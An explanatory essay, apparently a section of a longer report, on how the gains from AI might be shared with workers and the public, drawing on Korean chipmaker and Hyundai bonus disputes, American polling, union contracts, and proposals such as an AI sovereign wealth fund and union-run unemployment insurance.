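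Hiring of young people seems to have weakened. The same paper summarizes research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others using records from the payroll company ADP. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by around 6 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose and wages changed little. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in several Danish occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. That makes AI a less likely cause, unless employers froze hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. In that case, a bonus plan would not have reached the people who lost out, because they never joined the firm.

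*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) provides an older benchmark. It compared American firms whose patent applications the government initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. On average, workers received about 30 cents of each dollar of extra surplus that a patent created. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the application received roughly twice that share. The gains went mostly to men and to people in the top half of the pay scale, and starting pay did not change. Kline and colleagues interpret this as firms paying to keep senior staff, who are the most expensive to replace.

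Thirty cents is probably too high for ordinary office use of AI. A patent stops rivals from copying a product, so the firm has extra profit to share. But any firm can buy a chatbot subscription, so competition should turn much of the saving into lower prices. If AI also makes experienced staff easier to replace, they will have less power to claim a share of the gains. Memory chips are closer to the patent case, because only a few companies make them and demand has grown faster than supply.

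### Samsung's bonus for one division

Samsung Electronics agreed to share its chip profits under threat of a strike by as many as 48,000 people, settling the night before it was due to begin on May 21, 2026. Choi Seung-ho, a union leader, had told workers in April that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won (about $13 billion) of operating profit. 권 and 황 (2026) report in *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'* that the chip division will put 10.5 percent of its results into a new special bonus. Samsung will pay all of it in shares, according to 류 (2026) in *성과급 갈등, 현금 아닌 자사주로 풀어…삼성전자, 대기업 보상체계 새 기준 던지나*. Choi later told parliament that 80 percent of those who voted had approved the deal.

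The bonus is profit sharing rather than gainsharing, since the pool depends much more on memory prices than on how well employees work. The chip division made an operating profit of 142.9 trillion won in the first half of 2026. If "results" means operating profit, the pool for those six months would be 15 trillion won.

Estimates put the bonus for some Samsung chip workers at up to 600 million won (more than $400,000). Staff in the device division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, got about 6 million won each in shares. *Feud deepens between Samsung's device, chip divisions over incentives* (Nam, 2026) reports that in July one union set up a memorial altar at the company's Suwon plant to declare the device division dead.

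Device workers have two reasonable complaints. They argue that their division's profits helped pay for investment in chips. In 2023 the chip division lost about 15 trillion won, yet its staff got a 4 percent raise and Samsung kept investing in it. The memory boom has also hurt the device division, which buys memory for its products. The device division's operating profit fell from 8 trillion won in the first half of 2025 to 2.1 trillion a year later, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026). Samsung responds that pay should follow each division's performance.

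Samsung's chip division is large enough for free riding to be a problem. The dividing line also separated people whom the company could have assigned to either side. Kaiser's steelworkers had similarly resented colleagues on better bonus terms.

The bonus has split Samsung's unions. The largest, dominated by chip staff, had lost about 18,000 members and its majority status by June 4, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). A rival union made up mostly of device staff had 28,569 members by mid-July, 55 percent of the division's workforce. In August it demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each device employee, which would cost about 230 million won per employee and more than 12 trillion won in total. The division's head in effect refused. The chip workers' union has said it will bargain separately for 2027.

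The dispute continued into the autumn. The device workers' union planned rallies near the chairman's home from September 18. On November 4 organizers applied to register a sixth union at the company. The new union will probably focus on device staff, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). The largest union said that current and former leaders of the device workers' union were behind the plan. The device workers' union denied that internal disputes were connected to the plan.

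### SK Hynix and the promise of cash

SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival in memory chips, agreed in 2025 to pay out 10 percent of its operating profit in cash bonuses for ten years. The company expects an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). That would make a bonus pool of 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 employees.

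In August 2026 management proposed paying 60 percent of the bonus in shares. Production workers rejected the deal by 25 votes. The company then held about 60 briefings, where it explained, among other things, how it would make up for a fall in the share price. On September 16 the production workers accepted a version that pays the bonus half in cash and half in shares, with 57 percent in favour.

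More than 40 percent of voters opposed a bonus many times larger than most workers will ever receive. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that management had changed a promise it made only a year earlier. This is a mild form of the commitment problem, since the size of the pool did not change. Even so, some employees set up a new union that insists on cash, and it had about 3,400 members by mid-September. The settlement also lets the company defer up to 3 percent of wages in a year it makes a loss.

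Some shareholders have also sued SK Hynix's chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to operating profit need shareholders' approval. Korea's labour ministry has issued guidance that bonuses fixed as a percentage of profit cannot be the subject of a labour dispute. At a parliamentary hearing in October, a lawmaker asked whether the guidance undermined Samsung's May agreement, and Choi replied that the two sides had reached it voluntarily (권, 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*). If the guidance holds, unions will find it harder to strike lawfully over this kind of bonus, and employers will have less reason to keep paying it when profits fall.

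### Demands at other companies

Samsung's bonus encouraged workers elsewhere to ask for a share. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, describes demands for at least 30 percent of operating profit at the telecom company LG Uplus and at a shipbuilder. Workers at Kakao, which runs Korea's biggest messaging service, went on strike for the first time in June, seeking up to 15 percent. Some of these companies have little to do with AI. A company that shares generously may avoid disputes with its own staff but make workers at less profitable firms more dissatisfied.

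Workers in Taiwan, where the American chipmaker Micron has factories, made similar demands. Micron earned $28.2 billion in the quarter from March to May 2026. In September it offered its Taiwanese staff a package that included a one-off cash bonus of up to NT$1 million (about $31,000), roughly a sixteenth of the SK Hynix figure. The union instead wanted a permanent formula that would pay employees 15 percent of Micron's worldwide operating profit. By October 21 its members had voted 99 percent in favour of striking, according to 고 (2026), *삼전닉스가 불붙인 성과급 전쟁···마이크론은 파업, 한국은 노노갈등*.

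The chip workers used their strong bargaining position to claim more, as Swedish strikers did when electricity arrived, and were not resisting technology. Their disputes suggest that large, visible gains lead to arguments over how to divide them, and that a formula does not end those arguments. They are poor evidence about whether a share of the gains makes workers accept automation, because AI had increased demand for what the chip workers make.

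### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

Workers at Hyundai Motor have more to fear from the technology itself. The company plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its Georgia plant from 2028. According to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs*, the robots will first put parts in order for assembly, and Hyundai thinks they could assemble components by 2030.

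Hyundai's Korean union voted 92 percent in favour of authorizing a strike. It demanded bonuses of up to 30 percent of consolidated profit, guarantees that robots would not replace workers, and a veto over bringing in robots, insisting that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement".

Partial strikes began in July, and in August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each worker struck for 60 hours, which stopped the lines for 120 hours because the plants run two shifts. Industry estimates put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales, but *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives a lower figure of more than 1 trillion won.

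The settlement pays each worker:

- a raise of 100,000 won a month, about $72
- a bonus of four times monthly base pay, plus 12.7 million won
- 15 Hyundai shares and 500,000 won in welfare points
- an extra 200,000 won of summer holiday pay

헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that Hyundai Motor's wage deal is worth an estimated 40.84 million won (about $30,000) per worker. For the union's 39,638 members, that is about 1.6 trillion won. The bonus is a fixed sum, not the percentage of profit the union sought.

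The union did not get a veto over robots either. Hyundai agreed to share information openly about new businesses and technologies and to work with employees to respond to industry changes. Prokerala's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the union also shared its view that robotics and AI in physical machines are essential to its survival. Hyundai will hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028, and will raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the law changes. Hyundai also withdrew ten damages claims and asset seizures against the union. Members approved the deal on August 31 with 62 percent in favour.

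The 500 new jobs equal only about 1.3 percent of the union's membership, and the reported terms do not set a minimum workforce size. The higher retirement age could matter more. If workers stay five years longer, fewer leave each year, so replacing them with robots without layoffs would take longer.

Korean law already makes it difficult to dismiss employees. Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, told Bloomberg that this makes the recent bonus deals almost a free option for workers, who are protected in bad years and get extra pay in good ones. The break-even rule therefore gives a fairly favourable result for a mid-career Hyundai worker, who is unlikely to be displaced. The people most at risk, those Hyundai would otherwise have hired in the 2030s, had no vote.

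### What each settlement paid for

The settlements at the two chipmakers and at Hyundai cover different things, and the size of the payment does not predict how many workers approved.

| | Samsung chip division | SK Hynix | Hyundai Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the bonus | 10.5% of the division's results | 10% of operating profit | Fixed sum plus a multiple of base pay |
| Value per worker | Up to 600 million won | About 700 million won | About 41 million won, including the raise |
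| Form | Shares | Half cash, half shares | Mostly cash, with 15 shares |
| Reported terms on jobs or robots | None | None | 500 hires, information about new technology, later retirement if the law changes |
| Voters in favour | 80% | 57% | 62% |

Workers at SK Hynix were offered the most but supported their deal the least, probably because they compared it with the previous year's promise. Three votes are too few to establish a pattern, and the unions at Samsung and SK Hynix were not voting on any change to how people work.

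Hyundai's bonus also does little to test gainsharing, because workers receive it whether or not the company ever brings a robot into a Korean plant, so it gives them no financial reason to want one. The union's demand for 30 percent of profit would have been a better test. Workers would have received 30 percent of any profit the robots added, which would have given them a share of the gains from automation as well as the losses.

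The deal also does not establish that the union consented to the robots in exchange for money. The first Atlas robots will go to Georgia, outside the Korean union's reach, and the company and the union bargain every year. The union can accept the money now and reopen the issue of robots when Hyundai proposes them for Ulsan, its main Korean site. American dockworkers did much the same in October 2024, when they took a large raise and left automation for later talks.

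Chip workers' gains may not last, because their bonuses depend on a cyclical market. Samsung paid its chip staff no performance bonus for 2023, when the division lost money. If Samsung or SK Hynix later automated its factories during a slump, it would be asking for consent when it had little profit to share.

### Contracts that limit AI or charge for its use

Some unions have bargained over AI itself instead of over profits. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. Actors struck for 118 days that year. Their contract required studios to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them. If a studio used a replica of an actor it had hired for a production, it had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

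Under the actors' rule, actors receive everything a studio would have saved on their pay. This removes most of the financial reason to replace an actor who has already been cast, although the studio might still save on sets and crew. Employers would be unlikely to agree to such a rule for all staff, because they would pay for the technology without saving on wages.

The Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, took a cheaper approach. Its late 2023 contracts with the largest casino companies provide $2,000 for each year of service to workers who lose their jobs to new technology, including AI. A worker with ten years' service and pay of $60,000 would receive $20,000, or four months' income. That is about as generous as Armour's severance pay and far below the typical loss after a mass layoff.

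Workers can also receive their share of the gains as shorter hours. Some Australian dockworkers want a shorter week without a pay cut, arguing that they deserve part of the efficiency gains. Moving from 40 hours to 32 on the same pay, as OpenAI has suggested companies try, raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent. Danish chatbot users reported saving 3 percent of their working time in 2024, which would cover a cut of only about 1.2 hours a week. Few employers could therefore have paid for a four-day week from chatbot savings alone, though better AI could change that.

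A few employers pay staff for using AI rather than for what it saves. In 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths promised to add £1 million to its staff bonus pool if employees used Microsoft's Copilot a million times in a year, about four times per person each working day. The bonus did not depend on whether Copilot saved any time. Under a gainsharing formula, staff would have received money only if the firm produced more work per hour, but lawyers' output is much harder to count than a factory's.

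## Public opinion and legislation on AI, and how much of the hostility is about money

Samsung's chip workers could threaten a strike to get a share of the AI boom. Most people do not work for a company that earns much from AI, so they can influence how the gains are divided mainly by voting. American polls from 2026 suggest that many people expect to miss out on the gains, a concern that a payment could address. But they are often just as worried about hacking, loss of human control and the power of AI companies, and a payment would not ease those worries.

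### How negative Americans are about AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. The table shows three of these surveys.

| Pollster | Adults surveyed in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
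| Pew | 3,488, in June | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397, in March | More harm than good: 55% | More good than harm: 34% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 2,545, in October | Bad for society: 57% | Good for society: 42% |

The positive figures differ so much mainly because the questions were worded differently. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Ipsos made people choose a side, so its 42 percent includes many with mild opinions. Only 2 percent called AI "extremely good" for society, while 17 percent called it "extremely bad". Concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one when Pew first asked its question in 2021, and the ratio is now more than five to one.

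Hostility to AI crosses party and age lines. According to Roser, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans are more concerned than excited about it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55 percent of adults under 30 are too, the first time a majority of that age group has felt this way.

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), also from September, found that 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 percent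 were opposed.

These majorities may put little pressure on politicians, since few of the people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition did. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. Labow reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

### Who people expect to gain

The best-known evidence that Americans resent how the gains from AI are divided comes from organizations that campaign on the subject. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 adults in the workforce in June for *AI at Work* (2026), a report by Groundwork Collaborative. Groundwork is a progressive advocacy group, but Ipsos weighted the sample to match national benchmarks. Fifty-one percent expected business owners and executives to receive all or most of the benefits of AI at work, 6 percent expected workers to, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit.

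Workers with more education and higher incomes were more hopeful about how AI would affect their own jobs. Forty-six percent of workers with a college degree thought AI would improve their job, against 19 percent of those with a high school education. Ten percent of workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners. But about two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse in general, a view that varied little with income or education.

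Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026) reports that 63 percent of the public wanted companies to reinvest profit gains from AI in workers. Just Capital is a non-profit that ranks companies on how they treat workers and other groups, and it publishes these surveys to advise executives. Sixty-seven percent of institutional investors and analysts also favored reinvesting in workers, but corporate leaders preferred research and development (72 percent) and returns to shareholders (54 percent). Those two figures total more than 100 percent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one use, and choosing workers did not mean giving up another. "Reinvested in workers" could also mean training instead of pay.

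The same survey found that the share of the public expecting AI to help economic growth rose from 47 percent in fall 2025 to 59 percent in summer 2026, while concern about large-scale job losses did not fall. Promising more growth may therefore do little to reassure people, because many already expect it and doubt that they will benefit.

Independent polls support the general picture. *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent expect more. Opinion moved faster on a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) question that set no time limit. In March, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert,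 2026) describes similar pessimism about jobs and economic inequality across 37 countries.

### Which worries a share of the gains could answer

The October Ipsos poll is the most useful for separating the causes of hostility, because people rated several risks on the same scale. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the results, which the table combines with polls on data centres and AI companies.

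| Worry | Poll result | What a share of the gains could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% see a high risk | Nothing |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% see a high risk | Replace some income, if it reaches people who lose their jobs |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% see a high risk | Nothing |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% see a high risk | A lot, if the payments are large |
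| Human extinction | 33% see a high risk | Nothing |
| Electricity costs | Named by 72% of opponents of a local data centre | Cover the increase |
| Water use | Named by 64% of the same group | Little, where water is scarce |
| Leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or no trust in them | Little, unless people also get a say |

Money could help with jobs and inequality but not with hacking, the most common worry. The risk ratings also don't show why people oppose AI, since someone can fear hacking and still welcome the technology. They do allow some minimum estimates. Among Republicans, 47 percent said AI was bad for society but only 36 percent saw a high risk of greater inequality. So at least 11 percent of Republicans, nearly a quarter of those who thought AI was bad, thought so without seeing a high risk of greater inequality.

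Personal gain also seems to explain only part of people's views. Fifty-seven percent of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but only 49 percent thought it was bad for them personally, so at least 8 percent disliked it on other people's behalf or on principle. Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality. A cheque might make people more hopeful about their own prospects without changing their view of AI's effect on the country.

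The Associated Press and NORC asked adults about government priorities for AI rather than its risks. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted to protect workers. The same person can hold both views. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots turn on people. Compensation for lost work would not address that second worry.

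Publicity about AI safety has not made people noticeably more negative about AI overall. In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after warnings about AI agents acting on their own, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from 55 percent in March. Asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

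Polls that rank concerns provide less information about children and privacy. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, uses AI to prepare assignments and tests but wants the government to protect children, teenagers and privacy. Her concern is with the product itself, so better pay for teachers would not address it.

Many people also distrust the companies' motives. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 5 percent thought that organizations representing their interests were leading AI development, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Distrust makes a promise to share gains less valuable, because people doubt it will be kept. Workers at Kaiser Steel could strike when the bonus formula went wrong, but citizens promised an AI dividend could only vote.

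### Data centres and the electricity bill

Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own area, and 48 percent are strongly opposed, according to a Gallup poll reported in Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Quinnipiac put local opposition at 65 percent in March. The reasons for opposition in the table come from Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026).

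Electricity is the clearest case where money would resolve the complaint, because the complaint is about bills. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) describes a July survey of 3,424 adults in which most people in both parties wanted data centres to pay for upgrades to the electric grid. Making a company cover the costs it creates is simpler than sharing its profits, because nobody has to agree on a baseline for the savings and it does not depend on the company making a profit.

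But most people in the same survey also wanted a limit on how many data centres companies can build. Fifty-three percent were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38 to 60 percent. About half thought data centres would be at least somewhat good for jobs and technological progress, so many people apparently see local benefits and still want a limit. Lower electricity bills would probably win over some opponents, though not those who object mainly to water use or emissions.

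### What legislators say about AI and work

Legislators rarely propose compensation. *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a September 2026 study, covers 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model identified 5,317 speeches on AI and work and classified the responses they proposed. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model in nearly 98 percent of cases on whether a speech concerned AI and work.

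| Proposed response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and adoption | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and limits | Safeguards, worker voice, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% |

Compensation therefore accounts for about one mention in 43. This figure understates interest in sharing the gains, because robot taxes and stronger bargaining rights count as regulation. Mentions also don't show which policies pass, and a government could expand unemployment insurance without mentioning AI.

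Parties disagree first about whether AI threatens workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a view called it a threat. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally, and on balance favoured adoption. All kinds of party mentioned training about equally often, perhaps because it suits both those who want to speed AI up and those who want to protect workers from it.

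Anelli and colleagues found that workers exposed to robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Surprisingly, radical-right politicians mostly talk about national competitiveness rather than presenting AI as a danger to those workers. This fits the evidence from Trump's tweets that anger about automation often turns into policy on something else.

The study suggests that compensation is neglected because too few people may have lost out to AI so far to organize around it. Danish pay records, which show little effect of chatbots on earnings, are consistent with that. If that explanation is right, the debate could change quickly after large layoffs, but it is still small. In early 2026, 1.7 percent of speeches were about AI and about a third of those concerned work, so only around one speech in 175 was about both.

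### Laws on safety, layoffs and AI at work

American laws on advanced AI deal with safety and do not address how the gains are shared. In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to set out safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York enacted a similar one that December. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme before release. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development. According to ABC News, he said after meeting technology leaders in September 2026 that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

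The case for these safety rules would be the same if AI companies shared their gains generously. Sharing might increase political support for the rules, because voters who expected a dividend would have another reason to want the companies to avoid a disaster. But a dividend could also make voters reluctant to support a rule that cut profits, which gives people worried about safety a reason to be careful about how a sharing scheme is designed.

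Laws on layoffs mostly give workers time and information. Federal law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. Armour's meatpackers eventually got six months. Since 2025, New York has asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed to the layoffs. In November 2025, Hawley and Senator Mark Warner proposed that large companies and federal agencies report AI-related job losses to the Labor Department every quarter. Such reports would help a government decide whom to compensate if employers answered honestly, but an employer that expects bad publicity or a tax has a reason to attribute job losses to something else.

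Workplace laws address how managers use AI on the people they still employ. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers about any use of AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a broader bill that would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. Such laws give workers protection that a bonus cannot, since a share of the savings would not satisfy a worker dismissed by a faulty program.

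### A public stake in AI companies

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would put half the shares of the largest American AI companies in a public fund. The fund would pay dividends to the public and provide money for housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). According to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026), it would be worth around $7 trillion, and a first annual payout of 5 percent would give everyone in the country $1,000. An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public.

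Paying out 5 percent of a $7 trillion fund would take $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But large American companies typically pay out only a little over 1 percent of their share value in dividends. At 1.2 percent, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, about $250 a person, and would have to sell shares to pay the rest. It could do that indefinitely if share prices rose fast enough, but a fall in AI stocks would shrink both the fund and its payments to the public.

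Like Alaska's dividend, even the full $1,000 would replace only a small part of what a typical displaced worker loses. It would do more to reduce inequality, since a poor family of four would receive $4,000 that it does not get now.

Alaska's fund spreads its money over many investments, but this fund would depend on the AI companies. Voters would therefore have a more direct interest in the companies' success. So would the commission, which would be regulating the same companies whose profits paid for its dividends. If a safety rule reduced the companies' value by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion.

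Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that in a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69 percent supported the transfer of shares. She lists the objections that the transfer would violate property rights, discourage investment and rest on disputed forecasts of job loss, and that support may depend on how pollsters word the question. *Tell Congress*, a petition by the progressive campaign group MoveOn, backs Sanders's bill, which remains a proposal. OpenAI's plan for a wealth fund has the same general aim, but OpenAI would be a likely target of the bill.

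Support for sharing does not seem to replace support for restraint. If 69 percent of adults favour the fund and 86 percent favour safety standards that may slow AI down, at least 55 percent must favour both. Sanders also favours both, and according to *Meeting the Coming Wave*, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt the building of new AI data centres across the country. No poll has tested whether people who received the dividend would become less keen on the halt.

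### Taxes on the use of AI

A tax on AI use would raise money as the technology spreads, without the government having to own anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. At that rate, paying every American $1,000 a year would require AI companies to have annual revenue of more than $11 trillion, over a third of the country's present output. The tax could pay for retraining or larger unemployment benefits long before it could pay for a meaningful dividend.

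Such a tax would fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and on a call centre that uses it to replace its staff. An alternative is to change the taxes that already favour machines. An employer who pays a worker $60,000 also owes about $4,600 in payroll tax, but owes no payroll tax on software. The employer therefore saves money by replacing the worker with a $63,000 system, even though the system costs more before tax. Removing the difference in tax would slow only the automation that is profitable because of it. It would not help a worker whom a $30,000 system could replace.

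### Bargaining power and union-run jobless benefits

Unions and their allies would rather give workers the power to claim a share of the gains from AI than have a company or government decide that share. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 30, 2026) argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. The institute wrote it with a technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and others. The paper recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to organize a union and costlier for employers to break labour law. The House of Representatives passed versions in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

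The economist Dean Baker thinks the problem is easier than the debate about AI implies, and he doubts that an AI productivity boom is coming. Baker (2026) points out in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* that American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year between 1947 and 1973, and most people's living standards rose with it. About a third of private-sector workers then belonged to unions, compared with just over 6 percent now. He would raise the minimum wage, shorten the working week and, as Canada does, require arbitration when a company stalls on a union's first contract.

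Shorter hours are affordable at that rate of growth. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 36 without cutting pay raises the hourly cost of labor by 11 percent, which 3 percent growth would cover in under four years. A 32-hour week would take seven or eight years, and workers would get no raises in the meantime. Good national averages also hid some severe local losses, such as those of soft-coal miners in the middle of Baker's golden age. Stronger unions would help most where they have members, but many of the people AI displaces may work in offices that have never had a union.

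*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes a way to reach those people. Unions and similar organizations would run their own unemployment funds, and a worker could choose one instead of the state's. The worker's payroll contributions would go to that fund, which would pay benefits, help with the job search and offer retraining. Federal subsidies would supplement the contributions, and the government would certify the participating organizations.

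Having unions run the funds could avoid a political weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose past recipients had little reason to campaign for it. A union would have a lasting reason to defend its fund because members, staff and income would depend on it. Critics could object to the cost, since workers in threatened occupations would have the most reason to join a fund that promised good retraining. The state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits, so other contributors or federal taxpayers would bear the extra risk. Opponents of unions would also object to giving unions public money and a new way to recruit.

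The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, found in a poll with Blue Rose Research that at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides. That is a fairer test than a one-sided question, but the poll comes from the proposal's backers. Congress would have to pass a law to create the full system. Benefits would also need to be much larger to make up for displacement. Half of a $60,000 salary for 26 weeks is $15,000, which is more than many states pay.

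### Encouraging AI that makes workers more valuable

Compensation would matter less if AI raised the value of people's work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change: making workers more productive at their present tasks, making machines more productive, automating tasks, letting less expert people do expert work, and creating new tasks that need human expertise. They consider only the last clearly good for workers, because each of the others can reduce the demand for some workers' skills.

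They illustrate this with American aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 and need certification. One hypothetical AI tool watches through a camera and tells an untrained person which screw to turn, so the airline no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. Another suggests tests to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and helps with further training, so the mechanic can take on harder repairs.

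Under a gainsharing formula, these tools would produce the same bonus if they saved the same number of hours. If either one cut the hours for a given amount of maintenance by 20 percent, output per hour would rise by 25 percent, and an Improshare plan with an unchanged base would pay a 12.5 percent bonus. But the first tool would also make the mechanics' skills less valuable, and the airline could offer much lower pay in the next contract. Workers deciding whether to accept a tool would need to consider its effect on their bargaining position as well as on this year's bonus.

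Acemoglu and colleagues think companies invest too little in the second kind of tool because automation looks more profitable to the leading firms, earlier choices influence later ones, and many AI researchers treat outperforming people as the ultimate goal. Their nine suggestions include public investment in AI for health care and education, grants and competitions, changes to the tax code, more competition between companies, a stronger voice for workers, and protection against the use of their expertise without permission. They also suggest loosening occupational licences, which could let more people do skilled work but would remove some of licensed workers' current protection.

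These are directions for policy rather than a finished programme, and officials would have to guess which tools will help workers before anyone has used them. The argument also relies on AI being too unreliable to work alone, since a mechanic's assistant is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, whereas an automated system has to be nearly flawless. As AI improves, an assistant that suggests the right test to a mechanic almost every time may become good enough to direct an untrained worker, and the airline could make that change with a software update.

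## How far worker and public resistance slows the use of AI

Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but they can slow it only if they control something it needs. Workers have knowledge that AI systems may need to learn from, and managers decide how much their teams use AI. Some unions can refuse it under their contracts, and governments can refuse permits for data centers. Resistance has had its most measurable effect on data centers, but spending on them has kept rising.

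### Workers who keep their knowledge to themselves

Employers can train AI on records of their own staff at work, such as customer calls and screen recordings. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how workers respond when they learn this. In early 2025 they showed each of 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about what AI can do in an office. Only one explained that such systems learn from records of employees' work.

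Workers who saw that video were less willing to record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail, accept more monitoring, or hand over work-related material from private messages and AI chats. On an index that combines these answers, they withheld 35 percent more than the other group. Employers would lose a lot if workers acted on this, because in areas such as client relations and project management, more than 80 percent said they had expertise that their employer had never written down.

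The effect was much weaker when something real was at stake. The participants earned extra money by answering surveys, so the researchers asked to use that day's answers to train an AI that imitates survey respondents. Most people agreed, and the video about worker data made them only about 3 percent less willing. The researchers also asked how much people would charge to take a 100-minute survey to train such a model. Those who had seen the video asked for $13 more, a 25 percent increase, but that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers warned that they might buy someone else's data if the price was too high, the gap shrank to $4, or 10 percent. These figures imply that people who had seen the video asked for roughly $65 without the warning and $44 with it.

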